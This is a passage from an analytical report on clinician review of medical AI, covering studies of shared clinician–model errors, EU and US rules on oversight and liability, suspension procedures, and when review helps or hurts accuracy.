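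A limit based on the ratio to independence can also reject a very good model. For example, a model might be wrong about only ten of the 1,000 patients, all of whom the clinician also misdiagnoses. Independence would produce about one shared error, so the ratio is more than ten and the model exceeds the limit. Yet the model would never mislead a clinician who was right, and it could correct 85 of the clinician's 95 errors. Its double-fault rate of 1% is also lower than the 1.5% in the original example. Hospitals would do better to judge a model on the number of errors in each cell, and to use the ratio as a warning that clinicians will catch fewer of its errors than its accuracy suggests.

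In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 42 orthopaedic physicians in China and the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 40 written cases. The model misdiagnosed four cases, and most of the senior physicians also got each of those four wrong. Overall, a majority of the senior physicians were wrong on 17 of the 40 cases, so if their errors and the model's were independent, we would expect fewer than two shared errors. Forty cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the overlap looks high.

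The physicians still benefited from the model. After they saw its suggestions, average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.3% among the senior physicians and from 42.2% to 68.8% among the less experienced ones. No physician changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, but the model was seldom wrong on cases the physicians had got right, so there were few cases in which it could have misled them. The physicians also saw the same cases twice in one day, which may have helped them the second time.

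### Evidence on overlap

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of physicians and language models. It used 2,133 written cases from an online platform, 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians, and five models of the GPT-4 generation. Physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis 49% of the time, and the models failed 34% to 54% of the time.

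When a model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, so physicians could make up for many of the models' failures. But these rates also imply that a physician and a model both missed the diagnosis in roughly 24% to 34% of cases, depending on the model, which is more than the 17% to 26% expected if their errors were independent.

Zöller and colleagues nevertheless describe the errors as diverse, because they compared which wrong answer each reader gave. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to put the same wrong diagnosis first. This diversity is useful because a hospital that sees two different answers knows that at least one may be wrong. It also helps explain why combining physicians' and models' lists gave better results than using either alone. However, the platform had chosen its cases partly for their educational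 value, and the models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current practice.

Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement between the clinician and the model to an independent second clinician. In their example, these would be the 140 of 1,000 cases in which only one of the two was right, plus any of the 15 shared errors in which their wrong answers differed. If both gave the same wrong answer, nothing would prompt a second review.

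In breast screening, cancers that are hard for radiologists also appear to be somewhat harder for software. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 Australian women with cancer, each of whom had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had reported as normal. Experts who reviewed those mammograms judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have been acted on. Two AI models missed 17% and 20% of these cancers, compared with 10.5% and 12.7% of the rest.

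The models still found about four-fifths of the cancers that two radiologists had missed, so combining readers can be well worthwhile even when their errors overlap. But the better model found only 68.5% of the missed cancers before the researchers adapted it to Australian mammograms. Jiang and colleagues expect that the models would have raised more false alarms if the study had included a separate set of benign abnormalities.

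Clinicians' and models' mistakes overlap less on other tasks. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, the radiologist and the AI had only two misses in common among 197 hip fractures in which the broken bone had not shifted.

The paired-error audit remains untried. Amoei and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and know of no hospital deploying a language model that has published the four cells for its own cases and unaided clinicians. No hospital seems to have done so by early December 2026.

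The nearest equivalent is a study of software that finds fractures on X-rays. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026) examined emergency X-rays from November 2023 at one centre, where radiologists had no access to the software at the time, and later ran the software on the same images. Of 621 fractures, the software found 63 that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 71 that the software missed. Together with the published sensitivities, these figures imply that about five fractures were missed by both, compared with about eight if their errors had been independent.

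The reference standard may partly explain that low overlap. One radiologist decided which fractures were real, so any fracture that this person also overlooked would have counted as healthy bone. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of bleeding in the brain, shows the problem more clearly. Two radiologists and three AI products agreed that 3,517 of 3,902 scans showed no bleed. The researchers sent only the other 385 for further review, which confirmed 176 bleeds. If 0.5% of the 3,517 scans had contained a bleed, every reader would have missed about 18 bleeds, and the study could not have counted them. This is a form of the verification bias described earlier, so auditors measuring shared errors also need to check a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

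Gurabi and colleagues also looked at February 2024, when radiologists could consult the software while writing their reports. The software detected 57 fractures that were missing from the radiologists' reports. The radiologists' sensitivity was 90%, compared with 89% in November, a difference that could be due to chance. Some radiologists may not have opened the software's results, since using it was optional.

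## Legal duties, liability and the power to stop a system

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal law specifically requires a hospital to find out which mistakes its clinicians and models share. A hospital that did so and got a bad result might still be free to keep using the model. Whether anyone acts on an audit or review depends on whether somebody has a duty to look for faults, can get the data, has the power to stop the system, and may have to pay if it harms a patient. These often fall to different parties. For example, a doctor may notice a fault while the vendor holds the data and a hospital committee controls the software.

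### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. For a fracture detector, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is the hospital. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, and most diagnostic AI needs such an assessment, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026). Companies had asked whether devices already regulated under other laws would count as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes that question as settled since EU lawmakers reached a deal in May 2026.

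Article 14 is about design. The provider must build in the means of human oversight, or specify measures for the hospital to put in place. In the wording reproduced by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activemind.legal, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
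- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it safely

The provider of the hip fracture model described earlier would have to tell radiologists, for example, that the model cannot assess hips containing surgical metal, and would have to give the department a way to switch the model off.

Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in *The EU AI Act*. It must also give them the support they need, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), the hospital must also inform others and suspend use when it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or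 fundamental rights, even if nobody has proved a fault. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires little of providers. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers must enable awareness of the bias, and that the Act divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness may not achieve much, since the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still did worse when they received faulty advice. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of AI errors that human overseers must catch.

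### Which of these duties apply in December 2026

Hospitals do not yet have to meet most of these requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
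|---|---|
| Ban on prohibited AI practices | In force since February 2025 |
| Staff training in AI (Article 4) | In force, but weakened in 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot (Article 50) | In force since August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for systems listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
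| Assessment and incident reporting under EU device law | In force |

Guides written before the amendment still give the old deadline of August 2026 for high-risk systems. Hospitals may welcome the delay, since *The EU AI Act* cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. The amendment also softened the training duty, so hospitals and developers now only have to take measures to support staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough about it.

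Some products may stay outside the high-risk rules after 2028 because the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the amendment clarified this grace period. Except for systems intended for public authorities, a product sold before the deadline generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore have two similar fracture detectors and owe legal duties for only the newer one.

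The rules for devices could change again. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a European Commission proposal of December 2025 to move medical devices to a different part of the Act. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess devices, explains that the Act's requirements would then have reached developers through device law rather than directly. Lawmakers did not move devices, but the amendment allows the Commission to limit duties under the Act where device law gives equal protection. In September 2026 the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a separate reform of device law could still take medical devices out of the Act.

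### When American software escapes device regulation

In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device. If it does, the FDA can require evidence before sale and order a recall. The law of December 2016 sets four conditions for decision-support software to fall outside the definition:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
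3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A fracture detector fails the first condition because it reads images. A program that suggests an antibiotic might meet all four if it shows the test result, the patient's allergies and the guideline behind its suggestion. An alert for imminent sepsis would generally fail the fourth because the decision is too urgent for such a review.

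The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, is more permissive than the version it replaced. In 2022 the agency treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares developers from inventing alternatives, but a developer's judgement about what is clinically appropriate then helps decide whether anyone outside the company examines the product.

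The exemption depends on what the software allows a clinician to do. Developers do not have to show that clinicians review the basis for the advice, or that they catch errors when they do. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations barely helped clinicians who used a biased model. This is a reason to doubt that showing clinicians the basis for advice is enough, although the model read X-rays and would not have qualified for the exemption.

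### Generative AI devices and model cards

Generative AI fits these rules poorly because one product can do many tasks, and its written explanation of an answer may not reflect how it produced that answer. The FDA has proposed an approach to regulating medical devices based on generative AI and was receiving comments on it in October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they argue, the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The companies have the best access to the model, but only a hospital can test how it performs on local patients and in local routines.

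The US health department's certification rules for electronic records software had required developers to supply model cards for predictive tools. These cards gave hospitals a standard description of what a model was for and how its developer had built and tested it. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the department has finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes this requirement along with 14 certification criteria. The department expects the rule to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs.

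Yesil reports that Epic has promised to keep providing model cards voluntarily, while smaller developers have no obligation to do so. Yesil concludes that hospitals must now audit the models themselves. They may well need to, but losing the model cards does not legally oblige them to. Hospitals that already do little testing could end up knowing less about the models they use. A hospital with enough bargaining power can make the same information a condition of purchase.

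### State laws that require a clinician

Several American states have made clinician review or decision-making a legal requirement for certain tasks.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use software in deciding whether care is medically necessary. That decision must be "made only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" who is competent in the clinical issues involved. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity.

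Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis. One condition is that the practitioner "reviews all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the state medical board's standards. Practitioners must also tell patients that they use AI.

Illinois passed a law on AI in psychotherapy in August 2025. It bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own and forbids therapists to let AI produce treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional".

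These laws make it harder for an insurer or clinic to remove human reviewers altogether. The provisions quoted here set no standard for how long a review should take or how many errors a reviewer should catch. A Texas doctor who reads every AI-written note but misses most of the mistakes has still reviewed the notes. An insurer's doctor who approves the software's suggestions after a few seconds might also appear to comply, unless a regulator or court examines how the decisions were made.

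### The doctor's risk in accepting and overriding

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a thyroid case that shows how liability falls on the reviewer. The doctor sees a harmless cyst, but the AI tool warns of cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to an unnecessary procedure, while overriding it may delay a cancer diagnosis and expose the doctor to a claim.

Suppose a doctor meets this disagreement 100 times, and the tool is right in five. Always accepting the tool's output would send 95 patients for unnecessary biopsies, while always overriding it would delay five cancer diagnoses. Most of the 95 patients would have little reason to sue, and the doctor could defend the biopsies as a sensible precaution. But each of the other five would have a record showing that the doctor dismissed a correct alert. Fear of being sued may therefore lead doctors to accept alerts they believe are wrong, even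 where overriding them would be better for most patients.

*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* explains that a court might hold physicians responsible even when they follow an AI system's output, because they make the final decision and are expected to verify the output. Hospitals may share liability if they use untested tools, train staff badly or fail to provide oversight, and developers may be liable for a flawed system. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that, in practice, clinicians are exposed to liability that the manufacturer often disclaims.

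Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The argument is persuasive for faults a doctor cannot find. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly objects to blaming an endoscopist who cannot inspect the training data, change an update or detect drift. It would make developers responsible for stating the intended use and limits and for validating updates, and hospitals responsible for local testing, monitoring and incidents. Clinicians would remain responsible for interpreting the output for their own patients.

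The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has taken much the same position. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA issue brief, reported in November, that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians should not be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when they have little control over how the software is developed and deployed. Doctors would benefit from this division of responsibility. The brief does not change the law on who pays, but it could influence contracts, legislation and courts' views of reasonable practice.

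A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient harmed by a defective model will be able to claim against its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The patient must still show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume the defect.

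### Whether declining to follow a model is negligent

In 2019, Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would require doctors to use machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines were demonstrably better. Berz concludes that under English law, better average performance does not by itself create a duty to use or follow a model.

English courts do not normally find a doctor negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, a rule known as the Bolam test. Under a later case, Bolitho, that opinion must also stand up to logical scrutiny. The patient must prove that the doctor fell below this standard and that the failure caused the harm.

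A model's average score does not settle either point. Berz argues that a patient would have to show that the model's superiority mattered for this patient and this doctor, because a model that beats the average doctor may not beat a specialist. In Berz's view, a duty to follow an output could arise only if:

- the use of the tool was lawful and suited to the patient
- a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, had endorsed it
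- the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave that output

Even then, a doctor who departed from the output would not automatically be negligent, but would need a reason. In the thyroid case, the doctor might record that the nodule was entirely filled with fluid, or that the tool was known to misread such cysts. Berz says that "mere unease" would not be enough to justify refusing to use an endorsed tool at all.

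The same conditions help defend a doctor who follows a model that turns out to be wrong. Berz imagines a tool that misses a brain tumour, so the doctor orders no further tests. Relying on an endorsed tool would normally be reasonable, but it could be negligent if the patient was outside the tool's intended use or the doctor ignored other evidence of a tumour.

The requirement for an understandable output is the weakest part of this framework. Berz suggests meeting it with tools such as heat maps, but the hip fracture auditors treated heat maps as unreliable, and similar markings did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Berz accepts that such tools can overwhelm clinicians. A court could conclude that a doctor had understood the basis for an output when the doctor had only seen a plausible picture. None of the English cases Berz relies on involved AI, so courts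 could take a different view. The article also does not cover generative systems.

Standards will also change as doctors adopt these tools. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, use the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated tool is so established, accessible and well integrated that professionals can reasonably be expected to consider using it. That point will differ across countries and hospitals, since a doctor cannot be at fault for not using a tool the hospital has not bought.

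### How audits and records affect a claim

An audit can create new legal duties. Berz thinks that if a hospital learns a model works less well for a particular group, a doctor may have to tell patients in that group about the extra risk of misdiagnosis. If nobody has tested the model on the group, this duty may not arise. A hospital could therefore have less to disclose if it chose not to test the model. Berz partly addresses this problem by suggesting that relying on a model nobody had validated for the patient's group could be negligent.

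Records matter because a patient who cannot find out what the model showed the doctor will struggle to prove a claim. Berz points to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet*, in which an employer had failed to carry out required noise tests. The court judged the worker's evidence more favourably because the employer's failure had caused the gap in the evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court would not treat a missing call log the same way because there had been no duty to keep it.

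By this reasoning, a hospital that deletes a model's outputs faces more legal risk if it had a duty to save them. The log requirement in Article 26 would make that duty explicit in the EU, but it does not apply to medical devices until August 2028. England is outside the EU, so a duty there would have to come from data protection law, professional rules or ordinary record-keeping obligations. Berz recommends that hospitals record both the output and how the clinician weighed it.

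### From a clinician's report to a suspension

Suppose the thyroid tool starts flagging more harmless cysts as suspicious after an update. An endocrinologist overrides it for three patients in a week and reports the problem to the hospital's safety team. The endocrinologist can protect those three patients but may have no authority to switch the tool off for colleagues.

The safety team needs to know how the tool behaved before and after the update. The team can compare the tool's outputs with biopsies and later scans if the hospital has kept the logs. Until 2028, a European hospital may have to rely on its contract with the vendor to get the logs, as may an American hospital. The investigation could be delayed if a clinician fails to record overrides or the vendor refuses to explain what it changed.

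The hospital can stop using the tool at any time without a regulator's permission. It needs to decide in advance who can give that order, because a safety team without that power can only send its findings to another committee. Once Article 26 applies, a European hospital that has reason to think the tool is dangerous will have to suspend it and inform the provider and the national authority. American hospitals must report deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. An unnecessary needle biopsy would not usually count as a serious injury, so an American hospital could switch the tool off without telling anyone outside.

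If the vendor learns of the fault, it can withdraw the update for every customer. Device makers in the EU and the United States must report certain serious incidents and safety corrections to regulators. A vendor that releases a better version may still leave some customers on the old one, as Epic did with its first sepsis model.

If the vendor does not act, national authorities in the EU can order it to correct, withdraw or recall a device that poses an unacceptable risk. The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, a standard that a run of unnecessary biopsies might not meet. If the fault were in a records-based tool that met the four conditions for decision-support software, the FDA could not use its device recall powers, and each hospital would have to discover the fault and switch the tool off itself.

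## Review of a model that is more accurate than its reviewer

Clinicians who review a model's output remove some of its errors, but they also add errors when they override correct outputs. If the model is seldom wrong, they can add more errors than they remove and leave patients worse off. Laws that require clinician review are based on the assumption that it makes care safer, which may not hold for such a model.

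### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. The errors left after review are the model's errors that the reviewer missed, plus the correct outputs that the reviewer replaced with wrong decisions:

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps if the errors it removes, ec, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

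e > f ÷ (c + f)

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the model's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. The break-even point is 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or 3.2%. The table shows what this reviewer does to 1,000 outputs from three models.

| Model's error rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 19 | 3.9% |
| 3.2% | 19 | 19 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 12 | 20 | 2.8% |

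The formula assumes that c and f stay the same whatever the model's error rate, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If this reviewer's catch rate fell to 30%, the break-even point would rise to 6.3%, and review would increase a 5% error rate to 5.4%. Reviewers who learn to trust a good model may also make fewer false overrides, which would lower the break-even point. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, although they rarely are.

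In Sossavi and colleagues' mammogram study, the second readers caught 48% of the first readers' errors and wrongly overrode 5% of their correct readings. A second reader with those rates reduces errors only when the first reader is wrong more than 9.8% of the time (the break-even point). The first readers were wrong 25% of the time, so the second readers cut the error rate to 17%. If the first readers had been wrong only 5% of the time, second readers with the same rates would have raised the error rate to about 7.5%.

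A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still reduce its errors if they can tell when their own judgement is better. In the example from Amoei and colleagues, the clinician was wrong in 95 of 1,000 cases and the model in 75. If the clinician always replaced the model's answer with their own, errors would rise from 75 to 95. But suppose the clinician overrode the model only when very sure, and did so in 30 of the 60 cases where only the clinician was right and eight of the 80 where only the model was right. Errors would then fall from 75 to 53.

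### Models that beat physicians on written cases

On some diagnostic tasks, language models already make fewer errors than the doctors who might review them. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two internal medicine physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency doctor had seen them, and on admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them.

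The final version, published in Science in April 2026, covers 76 patients. At the nurse's assessment, the model's list contained the correct diagnosis or a very close one for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. These gaps amount to nine and 13 patients. In the earlier version, which had 79 patients, the model's lead over the better physician shrank from 11 percentage points at the nurse's assessment to four on admission, when the records held more information.

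OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and newer models have overtaken it, so a current model would probably do better on the same test. But the model and the physicians worked only from text, so the physicians could not examine or question the patients, which they would do in practice. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the study did not analyse where or for whom the model fails. A hospital would need that analysis to decide which outputs a clinician should check. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that emergency doctors often decide how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them, which is a different task from naming the disease.

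The study's most quoted result comes from five written cases about what to do next, on which the model o1-preview scored 89% and physicians with ordinary reference sources scored 34%. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that the scoring gave points for each correct item and took none away for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model that listed everything could beat a physician who wrote a short, sensible plan.

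The reference standard can also bias a comparison in favour of physicians. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* describes a test of seven models on the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best models agreed with the doctors' urgency rating for 61.7% of patients. Because the researchers treated the doctors' ratings as correct, a model that was right where a doctor had been wrong would have been scored as wrong.

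### Whether clinicians improve on the model

Even if a model does better than doctors, a doctor working with it might do better still. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of this. Fifty physicians were randomly assigned to work through up to six written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

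The physicians in that trial chose what to ask the chatbot, and nobody required them to check a complete answer from it. The result is therefore better evidence of how well they used an unfamiliar tool in 2023 than of how well they would review its output. *AI Consilium (2026)* summarises two later trials, one by Goh and colleagues on treatment decisions and one by Everett and colleagues on diagnosis. AI improved the physicians' scores in both, but physicians with AI did not clearly score higher than AI alone.

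In *First, do NOHARM*, a 2025 study since updated with newer models, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans scored higher when AI was available, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

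The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4, which has the same effect as a false override. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians had evidently thought of useful steps that the model missed, but they lost much of the benefit in how they combined their ideas with the model's.

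Reviews give a similar picture. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In the two that gave combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, clinicians scored 4.9 percentage points higher with a language model than without one, but the result of a similar new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not consistently beat it. There is too little evidence to settle whether a clinician and a model together do better than the better of the two alone.

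In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover far more experiments, from all fields. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results, and checked small samples themselves. On average, people working with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

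In some experiments people did better than the AI, so when the combination did worse than the better of the two, people had not always worsened the AI's results. In an earlier analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, the same team found that combining people and AI helped when people were better alone and hurt when the AI was.

The JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors relies partly on that analysis. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports two mechanisms the essay proposes. Experts tend to distrust advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate, and doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. In the formula, distrust raises the false override rate and lost skill lowers the catch rate. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical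 workflows by 2030.

Two of the four have financial interests in autonomous care. One is chief executive of an AI clinic company, and the other is an investor in that company and in OpenAI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulations. The essay also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

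Much less evidence comes from live care. The MASAI breast screening trial is among the strongest recent examples, but it had no group screened by software alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. The JAMA essay cites a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. That comparison supports automating this task, but it does not show whether having a clinician check each dose would have helped or hurt.

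A trial that could answer the question would assign patients to clinicians alone, AI alone, or AI with clinician review. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that rules on liability, regulation and payment make the AI-alone group hard to set up. Researchers also seldom measure what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, found that most measured short-term performance on a task and few tested accountability or patient safety.

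### Giving clinicians a smaller role

Price also wants less reliance on clinician review, because many clinicians lack the time or training to check a model and some places have no suitable clinician. Price does not base this argument on models being more accurate than doctors. In an interview with University of Michigan Law School, Price gives the example of a tool that does part of an ophthalmologist's job. If an ophthalmologist has to check every answer, the tool doesn't help a clinic that has no ophthalmologist.

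The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes Price's two-stage proposal. For now, regulators and hospitals would give reviewers a clear and limited job, with training and support. A hospital might ask a clinician to explain the result kindly to the patient or to check its accuracy, but it should specify which. In the longer term, developers would test how well some systems work with little clinician oversight in places with limited medical expertise. Once a system was in use, experts would audit random samples of its work.

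The first stage is easy to support, since a reviewer with a defined task is more likely to do it well. The case for the second depends on what care patients would otherwise get. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. A model could therefore help patients who would otherwise get no care, even if a specialist would serve them better. Most patients have some alternative to no care, though, so doing better than no care is a weak standard.

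In the United States, software built to work without a clinician would not qualify for the exemption from device regulation described earlier, so the FDA could require evidence before the software is sold. This would fit Price's proposal to replace some bedside checking with more testing by central bodies.

A hospital could also limit the clinician's role by dividing cases between clinicians and the AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its outputs too little weight. Rajpurkar suggests letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and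 AI divided the work, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

Dividing cases this way relies on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. If it is confident about 800 of 1,000 X-rays and wrong about 1% of those, eight wrong readings will be used in care without review. An auditor would have to check the confident cases in particular, because no one else reviews them.

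In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that allows software from Doctronic to renew routine prescriptions. Under the plan announced then, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they take effect. After that, the software issues renewals itself and physicians audit them later. Renewals are a cautious place to begin because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it.

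Checking 250 renewals would reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the software makes a serious error once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 will contain none. If it then issues 10,000 renewals a month, about ten patients a month would receive a dangerous renewal, and auditors checking a random 500 each month would have only a 39% chance of seeing any of them. A pilot like this therefore also needs other ways to find serious errors, such as pharmacists' reports and hospital admissions.

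### Reasons to keep clinician review

One objection to removing the reviewer is that a model that is accurate on average can still make rare, severe errors. Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. When the model is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer in the first table removes 12 errors and adds about 20. Review would still reduce total harm if the errors removed were on average more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the errors added. That is likely if a false override leads only to an extra blood test, but less likely if it cancels a treatment the patient needs.

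This objection is weaker if reviewers overlook the severe errors. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, which reviewers often find hard to notice. The objection also weakens as models improve. If a model had a 0.5% error rate, the same reviewer would remove three errors in 1,000 outputs and still add about 20. Each error removed would then have to be nearly seven times as harmful as each one added for review to break even. A hospital could keep the benefit of review by limiting it to the decisions where mistakes would be most dangerous, or by telling reviewers to override the model only when they have a specific reason.

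Clinicians also have information that the model lacks. They can see that a patient is short of breath or feel that an abdomen is rigid, though the physicians in Brodeur and colleagues' test had no such information. Better reasoning will not make up for a fact that nobody entered. This advantage will shrink if hospitals give models access to images, sound and monitoring data, but some relevant facts will probably remain outside the record for a long time.

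The clinician could give the model this knowledge before it answers, rather than use it to check a finished answer. *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports on a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses in complex cases. But a model can also copy a clinician's opinion, as the trial cited by Amoei and colleagues showed. The clinician would therefore do better to report what they saw and heard, and withhold their own diagnosis until the model has answered.

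Review also affects consent, accountability and trust, which do not depend on who is more accurate. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which more than half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. The survey also found that healthcare providers underestimate how comfortable patients are.

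Other surveys suggest more reluctance.

| Survey of US adults | Finding |
|---|---|
| Ohio State University, 2026 | 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024 |
| Verasight, May 2026 | 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines |
| Pew, reported in August 2026 | 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them when using AI in their care |
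| Pew, reported in October 2026 | 60% would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment |

The first figure comes from Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) and the second from Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026). The Pew results appear in Kikuchi (2026), *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, and in *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). Question wording may explain some of the difference from Gallup, since people may be more willing to accept AI decisions when they are told that a clinician can overrule them.

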